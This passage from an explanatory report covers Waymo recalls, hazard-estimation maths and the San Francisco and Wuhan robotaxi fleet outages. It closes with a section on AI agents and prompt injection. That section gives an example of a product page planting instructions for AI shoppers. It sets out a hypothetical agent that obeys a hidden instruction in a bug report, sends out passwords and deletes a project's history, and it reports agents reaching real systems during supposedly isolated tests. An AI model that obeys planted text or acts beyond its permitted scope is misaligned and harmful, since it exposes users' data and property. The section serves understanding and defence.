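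The first event that Waymo traced to the fault took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report.

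By then Waymo's engineers were examining a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and they identified the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update on all 3,067 affected vehicles. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December the company decided to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

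Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That ability offers some protection but doesn't fully replace the rule, which is useful partly because a child can step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor could have seen them. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district about a car that drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road.

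### Violations after the school-bus update

Austin's school district recorded 19 incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Waymo installed its November update in stages, so some of those cars may not have received it yet.

That explanation cannot apply to an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update was complete. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were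 still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

The November update may have worked as intended here, because the car stopped and set off only after it received the wrong answer. The engineers had removed one cause of the behaviour, but the wrong answer caused it again, so the children at the bus stop faced the same danger as before.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. Most of the reported school-bus incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. NHTSA still listed the query as open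 in early December.

The incidents continued after the update, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 70%, there would have been more of them in the later period (35 × 0.3 = 10.5, against 9). Waymo's reply is also consistent with a large improvement. But a car that passes a school bus gets a citation only if a camera or police officer records it, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

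### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within six months, its cars had driven into construction zones in two of those areas, as the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said that in these events the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. For instance, a car avoiding a slow lorry might treat a gap between two cones as a way past.

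Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about a ride through a construction zone that month. He saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving and started to update the software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, which offers some protection even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

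The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo reported that its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

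Another car, a Waymo, tried to overtake police who were making a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a police car with its lights on drives slowly from side to side across all the lanes, holding back traffic so that workers ahead can clear debris or deal with an accident. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down on first seeing it because the police clearly didn't want anyone to pass.

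California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures taken since May. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended freeway service in other states, its second pause of the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

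On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company said that the 11 closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and that none caused a collision or injury. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

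The first recall followed 13 events in 38 days and the second followed 11 in 40 days, which suggests that the June update did not solve the problem. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's fleet had grown and it had added Austin to its freeway service in September. The two recalls may also define a closed lane differently. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped.

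### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for the same number of vehicles, covering junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped before the line. Vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden from view.

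The car had recognised the officer's signal correctly, but its software stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. The software in the Uber crash in Tempe also discarded information it still needed.

Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault. It began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Designers of such an update have to decide how long an officer's instruction should last. A ten-second limit could run out while a long line of lorries still hides the officer, but with no limit the car may stay at the junction after the officer has left. A human driver can look for other clues, such as whether drivers on the other side have started moving.

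### Heavy-tailed hazards

Each recall deals with one kind of situation. Waymo's May 2026 recall, for example, covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Its cars have also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. If much of the remaining risk comes from thousands of rare kinds of problem, fixing them one at a time will reduce it only slowly.

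Philip Koopman, one of the two authors of *Redefining Safety*, made this argument in 2018 in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. A calculation with invented figures shows how it works. Suppose that hazards of one type occur at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability that this type has not occurred after t miles is e^(−λt). If engineers fix each type perfectly the first time it occurs, the hazard rate they can expect to remain is

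sum over all types of λ × e^(−λt)

One car might face ten types of hazard that each occur once per 100,000 miles. Another might face 1,000 types that each occur once per 10 million miles. Both cars encounter one hazard per 10,000 miles on average, so a short test would not distinguish them.

After a million miles, each of the ten common types would have occurred ten times on average if no one had fixed it. The chance that a given type has not occurred is e^(−10), so about 0.005% of the original risk remains. Each of the 1,000 rare types would have occurred 0.1 times on average, so e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the risk remains. With the rare types, the engineers would have found and fixed about 95 types and reduced the risk by less than 10%.

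The last column of the table shows a mixture in which ten types each occur once per 100,000 miles, 100 once per million, 1,000 once per 10 million and 10,000 once per 100 million. Each group contributes a quarter of the original risk.

| Miles driven | Risk left: ten common types | Risk left: 1,000 rare types | Risk left: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 99% | 82% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 90% | 57% |
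| 10 million | almost 0% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 million | almost 0% | 0.005% | 9% |

In the mixture, each tenfold increase in mileage removes roughly another quarter of the original risk. A small fleet might drive the first million miles in a few months, but it would then have to drive nine million more to remove the next quarter.

A large fleet can cover such distances. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. On the assumptions above, that would have been enough to find nearly all of the 1,000 rare types. But the school-bus fault appeared in software Waymo released in August 2025, so those miles could not have revealed it.

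The calculation may be too pessimistic because one fix can work for several types. Slowing down whenever the car may be in a construction zone helps with many layouts of cones and signs, including ones that no engineer has seen. If each fix removed ten similar types, the 1,000 rare types would form 100 groups that each occur once per million miles. After a million miles, 37% of the risk would remain instead of 90%. The total risk can also be low even if the tail is heavy, and Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

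School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo's engineers clearly knew about both, so rarity alone does not explain the recalls. The engineers did not foresee certain combinations, such as a stopped school bus together with a prediction that the car was in the bus's way. Koopman's argument still applies if such combinations are numerous and individually rare, but the 11 closed-lane events after the June update suggest a more ordinary problem, since engineers had already seen this kind of hazard and had not managed to fix it.

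### The Good-Turing estimate

Developers cannot use the formula directly, because they don't know how many types of hazard exist or how often each occurs. The Good-Turing estimate requires neither. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Biologists use it to estimate how many of the animals in an area belong to species they have not yet caught.

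Suppose that engineers record N hazardous events, and that N₁ types of hazard appear exactly once in the record. Then

share of the total hazard rate due to unseen types ≈ N₁ / N

In the case with 1,000 rare types, engineers who drive a million miles and fix nothing can expect 100 events. Each type has a probability of 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 9.05%, of occurring exactly once, so about 90.5 types should appear once. Dividing by the 100 events gives an estimate of 90.5%, which is the same as the share of risk remaining when engineers fix each type at its first occurrence. For the ten common types, almost every type appears several times, and the estimate is again about 0.005%.

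The results match because both calculations measure the risk from types that have not occurred. Over t miles, the expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of λt × e^(−λt), which is t times the remaining hazard rate in the earlier formula. The expected number of events is t times the total rate. Dividing the first number by the second cancels t and leaves the share of the total rate that comes from unseen types.

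The method fails if engineers record only failures and fix each type when it first occurs. No type would then appear twice, and the estimate would be 100% for both the ten common types and the 1,000 rare ones. Engineers can avoid this by counting how often each triggering condition recurs after the fix.

### How the recalls violate the assumptions

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that events occur independently and that the rate of each type stays constant. It also assumes that somebody records every event and can tell which events belong to the same type. The calculation of remaining risk further assumes that each fix works perfectly and creates no new hazard.

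Waymo's freeway update is the clearest violation of the assumption about fixes. If 30% of fixes had no effect and nobody noticed, about 30% of the risk from the ten common types would remain after a million miles, instead of 0.005%.

The school-bus fault violates the assumption of constant rates, because a software release made a previously acceptable feature hazardous. Expanding the service also changes the rates. Before November 2025, Waymo's passenger service did not use freeways, so its record could contain few or no closed freeway lanes. An estimate based on that record would apply only to the software and roads in use at the time.

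The freeway events were not independent either. The June recall involved six cars that drove past ramp closures in Phoenix and seven that drove between cones in the Bay Area. Neither type appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0 / 13, or 0%, which would suggest that no other types remain. But all 13 events occurred on three days, probably because one closure can cause the same error in every car that reaches it. If each day counts as a single event for each type, ramp closures appear twice and driving between cones once, and the estimate becomes 1 / 3, or 33%. Three events are far too few to support either estimate, but the comparison shows how clustering can make a list of hazards look complete.

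The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. If "passes a stopped school bus" is one type, the incident on 12 January 2026 repeats a known hazard. If they instead sort events by cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant is a new type that has appeared once, which raises the estimate. Broad categories produce reassuringly low estimates because almost every event fits an existing one. Sorting by cause is more useful for deciding what to fix, but engineers may not know the cause until months after the event.

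Finally, the record of incidents is incomplete. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry, it knew of one incident and thought others were highly likely. The bus in the NTSB's case carried cameras that photograph passing vehicles, but a temporary lane closure may have nothing similar. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known school-bus event, for which nobody issued a citation. Such monitoring is less dependable for closed lanes, because software that fails to recognise a closure may record the drive through it as normal.

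## People's reactions and failures shared by a whole fleet

People learn how driverless cars behave and adjust to them, so earlier data no longer match the traffic. Counting hazards one at a time misses this because it assumes the hazards are fixed. The cars in a fleet also share software, maps and a support centre, so one event can stop many of them at once. Testing a single car reveals neither effect, however many miles it covers.

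### How people behave around driverless cars

In their 2016 study *Ghost Driver*, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues observed how pedestrians reacted to a seemingly driverless car before such cars were common. They hid the driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat and filmed people meeting the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 participants reported seeing no driver, yet managed the encounter smoothly unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

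In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to study how people behave once they know the car, which a first encounter can't show. In his model, a pedestrian and a car each benefit from going first, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Many pedestrians wait on the kerb because a human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. If a car reliably gives way, pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity, so it makes slow progress through the city. The model predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

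Drivers may copy the short following distances of automated vehicles. In a 2014 simulator study by Magali Gouy and colleagues, volunteers drove beside platoons of automated vehicles spaced either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds apart (about 8 m or 39 m at 100 km/h). The volunteers left shorter gaps beside the tighter platoons and spent more time less than a second behind the vehicle ahead. A gap of 8 m may be safe for vehicles that coordinate their braking by radio, but a person needs about a second just to react.

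Drivers can also misjudge what a cautious self-driving car will do. A driver who expects the car ahead to pull into a gap in traffic may hit it when it stops instead. Francesca Favarò and colleagues (2017) examined 26 crashes reported by companies testing self-driving cars in California, and about six in ten were rear-end collisions. The reports don't show whether such misjudgments or the ordinary risk of slow city driving led to these collisions, and they include minor bumps that human drivers would rarely report.

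Machines react to each other too. Waymo added a feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses too close. In August 2024, its cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park at night set off one another's horns and woke the neighbours. Testing one car alone on a track would not have revealed the problem, because this feature responds only to other vehicles.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

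Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Suppose that a robotaxi predicts what share of the pedestrians waiting at a corner will step out in front of it, and slows down more when it expects a higher share. Pedestrians notice the slowing and step out more often. With invented numbers, the response might be

actual share = 5% + 0.5 × predicted share

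Engineers start by predicting that 5% of pedestrians will step out. Once the cars are in service, 7.5% do. With each retraining on new data, the cars slow down more and the share rises, first to 8.75%, then to about 9.4%. It settles at 10%, where the prediction matches pedestrians' behaviour. Every version's prediction was accurate on the data recorded before its release, but all except the last were too low soon afterwards.

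The process settles because a rise of one point in the prediction changes behaviour by only half a point. If the response were a full point, each round of retraining would add another 5 points until almost everyone stepped out. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the training penalises errors. The stable result may still be a bad one, such as a car that hardly moves because it correctly expects people to step out all the time.

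To put a limit on this kind of error, a developer would need to know how strongly people respond. A warehouse manager can keep the response near zero by forbidding workers to walk in front of the robots. On a street, a developer could compare how people respond to more and less cautious cars at similar corners, but a month's trial won't reveal a habit that takes a year to spread through a city.

### How emergency crews adapt

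*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the routine firefighters have developed for moving a driverless car out of their way. A firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's outside microphone. If remote staff can't reposition the car, they may release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away, but the firefighter isn't fighting the fire during any of these steps.

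Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo car to make it call support, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The summary also reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Without a count of uneventful encounters, these figures don't show how often problems occur.

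Most of these workarounds end with a call to the operator's staff. They work well when one car stalls, but when many cars stall across a city at once, the same few people have to handle all the calls.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage (2025), explains that a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. The car waits until someone answers.

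The times in the table come from that city filing, Waymo's (2026) filing answering the state regulator's questions, and the mayor's text messages. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces them.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Traffic lights begin to fail. For some hours, Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble. | Waymo |
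| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and has to move it. | SFMTA |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to call cars back to the depot because its own buildings have lost power. | Waymo |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number. | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
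| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocks one unit. At 5:53, a dispatcher is still on hold. | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars. | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he named are clear. | Mass Transit |

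Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule mostly worked. The failure began when the cars sent more confirmation requests than the remote assistants could promptly answer. Cars waiting at junctions then added to the congestion. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Someone may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistants deal with each car separately.

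Waymo's hotline for first responders, the next source of help, failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, rang it 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA adds that on 8 June 2025 Waymo had dealt with an earlier problem only after a text from the mayor, so the hotline's weakness was not new.

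Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. People had to retrieve them in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. (Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.) Waymo says that not all the stops involved dark signals and that ordinary traffic caused some of them. But the 96% figure doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

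The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. These figures are probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Crews recorded at least four incidents in which they moved stalled cars, but Waymo knew of only two. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway.

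### A queue with 20 helpers

Suppose that a support centre with 20 helpers serves 1,000 cars, each of which needs one minute of help every two hours. The centre receives 1,000 / 120, or about 8.3, requests a minute, so about eight helpers are busy at any moment. If requests arrive independently, and the time each one takes varies randomly around a minute, a standard queueing formula gives a chance of about one in 2,300 that a car has to wait for a free helper, so the centre would look generously staffed to anyone who watched it for a month.

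Suppose a power cut makes all 1,000 cars request help at once. Twenty helpers can deal with 20 cars a minute, so the last cars wait 50 minutes before they can move.

This can happen even if the cars don't send their requests at the same moment. The centre can handle 20 requests a minute, only 2.4 times the normal number. If each moving car reaches a doubtful junction every ten minutes, 1,000 cars send 100 requests a minute at first. The queue grows until only 200 cars are still moving, and they send 20 requests a minute. The other 800 are standing at junctions, each for about 40 minutes.

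Doubling the number of helpers to 40 would still leave 600 cars stopped for 15 minutes each. If the cars could instead cross nine out of ten dark junctions without asking for help, requests would fall to about ten a minute and the original 20 helpers would be enough.

Real staffing is close to that in the example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US companies how often their cars request help, and none disclosed this, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate how large a surge in requests its support centre could handle.

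### Changes after the outage

Waymo said that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. This is consistent with the queue example, since a few dozen cars can't overwhelm a centre that normally serves thousands. The company has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. In the example, reducing requests helps more than doubling the staff. Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had trained its hotline staff better and begun to sort problems by urgency, but it would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

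At that hearing, the city's emergency director objected to her crews becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A supervisor contrasted the 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds he said a new state law requires. The city has asked regulators to make operators write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse those plans with local agencies. In August the state gave final approval for Waymo to serve the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California, though the company plans to expand gradually, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

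Marking a blackout on the map deals with traffic signals that have lost power, but an earthquake could also fill streets with rubble and cut the mobile network. The cars would then have other reasons to request remote help and perhaps no way to do so. Philip Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote staff.

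### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly one in ten stopped.

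Unlike the San Francisco failure, which was set off by an event outside the company, the Wuhan failure may have started inside it. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stops to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' fallback of halting where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. The explanation remains unconfirmed, since neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If it is right, each car behaved as designed, and the danger came from a hundred cars stopping at once on main roads.

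A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or its remote help to manage the situation with its own onboard systems. A single server failure would then no longer block a hundred lanes, provided that the cars can find somewhere to go.

Baidu's outage led China to stop issuing new robotaxi licences in April and review the whole industry until late June. Apollo Go was back in parts of Wuhan by early August, about four months after the outage, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

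### The advantages of a shared fleet

The links that allow a whole fleet to fail together also allow it to improve together. Waymo replaced the faulty school-bus software across its fleet in under two weeks, whereas a human driver who learns to watch for something odd at a junction doesn't pass that knowledge on to the city's other drivers. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, so it would meet a hazard that occurs once in ten million miles about every two and a half weeks, while a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years.

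An operator can also order its whole fleet off the road, as Waymo did in San Francisco, which no mayor can do with human drivers. The order would have been more useful at 3 pm than at 5:55, but the new alert should make an earlier decision possible. The comparison should also include everyday safety. Waymo claims that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if the true reduction were half that, it might justify a few evenings of blocked streets, unless an earthquake struck on one of them.

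Fast updates spread mistakes as quickly as fixes, and the school-bus fault arrived in an update. Operators can limit the damage by installing new software on a few cars first. This catches errors that one car can make alone, but it wouldn't have revealed the backlog in San Francisco, which took hundreds of cars to create. Running two different versions of the software would keep half the fleet going after some faults, but it would be expensive, and both halves would still encounter the same dark traffic signals.

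A shared flaw also gives a regulator reason to stop every car at once, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

### Why a per-vehicle failure rate does not bound a fleet-wide event

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car is stalled 0.1% of the time. If the cars stall independently, one is stalled on average, and the chance that more than ten are stalled at a given moment is about one in 100 million. If every stall has a shared cause, all 1,000 are stalled at the same time for nearly nine hours a year. Each car is stalled equally often in both cases, so testing one car cannot reveal whether stalls are independent or shared.

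Real fleets lie somewhere between. If p is the share of time that a car is stalled, n the number of cars, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number stalled is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of just 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11. A test with two cars would almost certainly miss such a weak correlation. The multiplier grows with the number of cars, so doubling the fleet makes the effect larger.

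The harm can grow faster than the number of stalled cars. Traffic can usually get around one stalled robotaxi, but during the power cut six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo.

A limit on fleet-wide events therefore needs its own evidence, which accumulates slowly. A thousand cars running for a year provide a thousand car-years of data on faults that affect cars separately, but only one year of data on city-wide power cuts. A warehouse operator can gather evidence sooner by switching off the lights on a Sunday and observing the robots. A robotaxi company can't cut power to a third of San Francisco for a test, and it controls neither the power grid nor the mobile network its cars depend on. It can still limit the severity of such an event by capping the number of cars in a district and by building cars that can clear a junction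 without asking for help.

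## AI agents acting on the open internet

An AI agent depends on text that its operator does not control, much as a robotaxi fleet depends on streets and power grids. The agent reads emails, web pages and files, many of them from strangers, and then sends messages, changes files or spends money. To make it misbehave, an attacker may only need to write something that it will read.

Developers can set an upper limit on the damage an attacker's text causes by restricting which tools the agent has. Limiting how often the text succeeds is less practical, because attackers can reword it endlessly and keep trying.

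### How an agent works

A language model takes a text and produces a likely continuation, so on its own it can only write. To build an agent, developers connect the model to an ordinary program that carries out some of what the model writes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The agent's program gives the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as "search email" and "open web page". The model writes a request to search the email. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues, perhaps by opening the dentist's booking page. This repeats until the model writes a final reply to the user. This loop resembles the robotaxi's, with text in place of camera pictures and tools in place of steering and brakes.

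In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an "open agentic system" as one with a language model that plans, tools that can change things, memory that lasts between tasks, access to a computer or cloud account, and add-ons from outside developers. They point out that the sequence of steps is only partly fixed before the agent starts, because each result can alter the plan. Engineers therefore cannot check every path in advance. Memory makes checking harder, because a misleading sentence the agent saves during one task may influence a later one.

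### Why the internet is an open environment

An agent on the internet may read product reviews, emails and shared documents that anyone can write or edit, rather than only a fixed set of manuals that a company's staff have checked. A page that was harmless when a developer tested the agent may be different an hour later.

An agent's tools can also come from strangers. OpenClaw, a free agent that people control through messaging apps, became hugely popular in early 2026. Its open marketplace for add-ons let non-programmers extend the agent easily, but also let attackers distribute malicious ones. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that a security company's first audit found 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857, or about 12%, and that the known total later reached 1,184.

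Some of an agent's actions are irreversible. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a programmer asks an agent to summarise bug reports. The agent follows instructions hidden in one report, sends the programmer's passwords to a stranger and deletes the project's history. The programmer can change the passwords but cannot take back the copies already sent. In the logs, the agent's actions all look ordinary.

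A test environment may be more open than its designers believe. In 2026, agents reached the systems of real organisations during tests that developers had assumed were isolated.

### Prompt injection, step by step

A prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. In a harmless case, a user asks an agent to compare three toasters, and one seller has put an instruction on its product page for AI assistants to end their replies with a short poem about toast.

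When the agent opens the page, the program adds the page's contents to the text the model is working from. That text now contains the user's request for a comparison and the seller's request for a poem. If the model also follows the seller's request, it gives the user a comparison followed by a poem.

The poem is harmless, but the seller has controlled part of the agent's behaviour without access to the user's computer or account. The harm from a different instruction would depend on the agent's tools. It could lead an agent that can only write a comparison to recommend the wrong toaster, or an agent with a payment card to buy it.

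The seller also doesn't need to know who will visit. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic warns that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Thousands of agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake, so one page can cause many failures at once, as one power cut did in San Francisco.

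### Why a database can separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose that a program looks up a customer by inserting the name into a command:

SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If the customer is called O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command, which causes an error. An attacker can exploit this by entering a "name" that contains a working command. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the queries.

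A parameterised query prevents it. The program first sends the command with a placeholder:

SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name, then uses the name only as a value to look up, so no name can become an instruction.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why language models have no equivalent. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly estimates

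p(next token | all the tokens so far)

The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the seller's sentence as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but the markers are also tokens, and the model still computes its output from the entire sequence, including those instructions.

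A rule to ignore every instruction in outside material would also make agents less useful, because users ask them to follow the installation steps on a web page or do what a colleague's email requests. The agent then has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow.

David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. OpenAI admitted much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline and the admission are compatible, because successful attacks can become very rare in tests even if no one can prove that attacks will always fail.

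### Measured success rates

An attack success rate means little unless we know how strong the attacker was, how many attempts they made, and whether they could adapt to the defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition in which the security company Gray Swan invited people to attack AI agents. Competitors made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, and could revise their text after each response. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

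Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. They still found at least one successful text against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. Texts that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop a text against a well-defended agent and reuse it against others.

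Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since real attackers rarely know as much about their target as the competitors did. But the rates reflect only the attacks these competitors devised in three weeks, and a criminal group with more time might find more effective ones.

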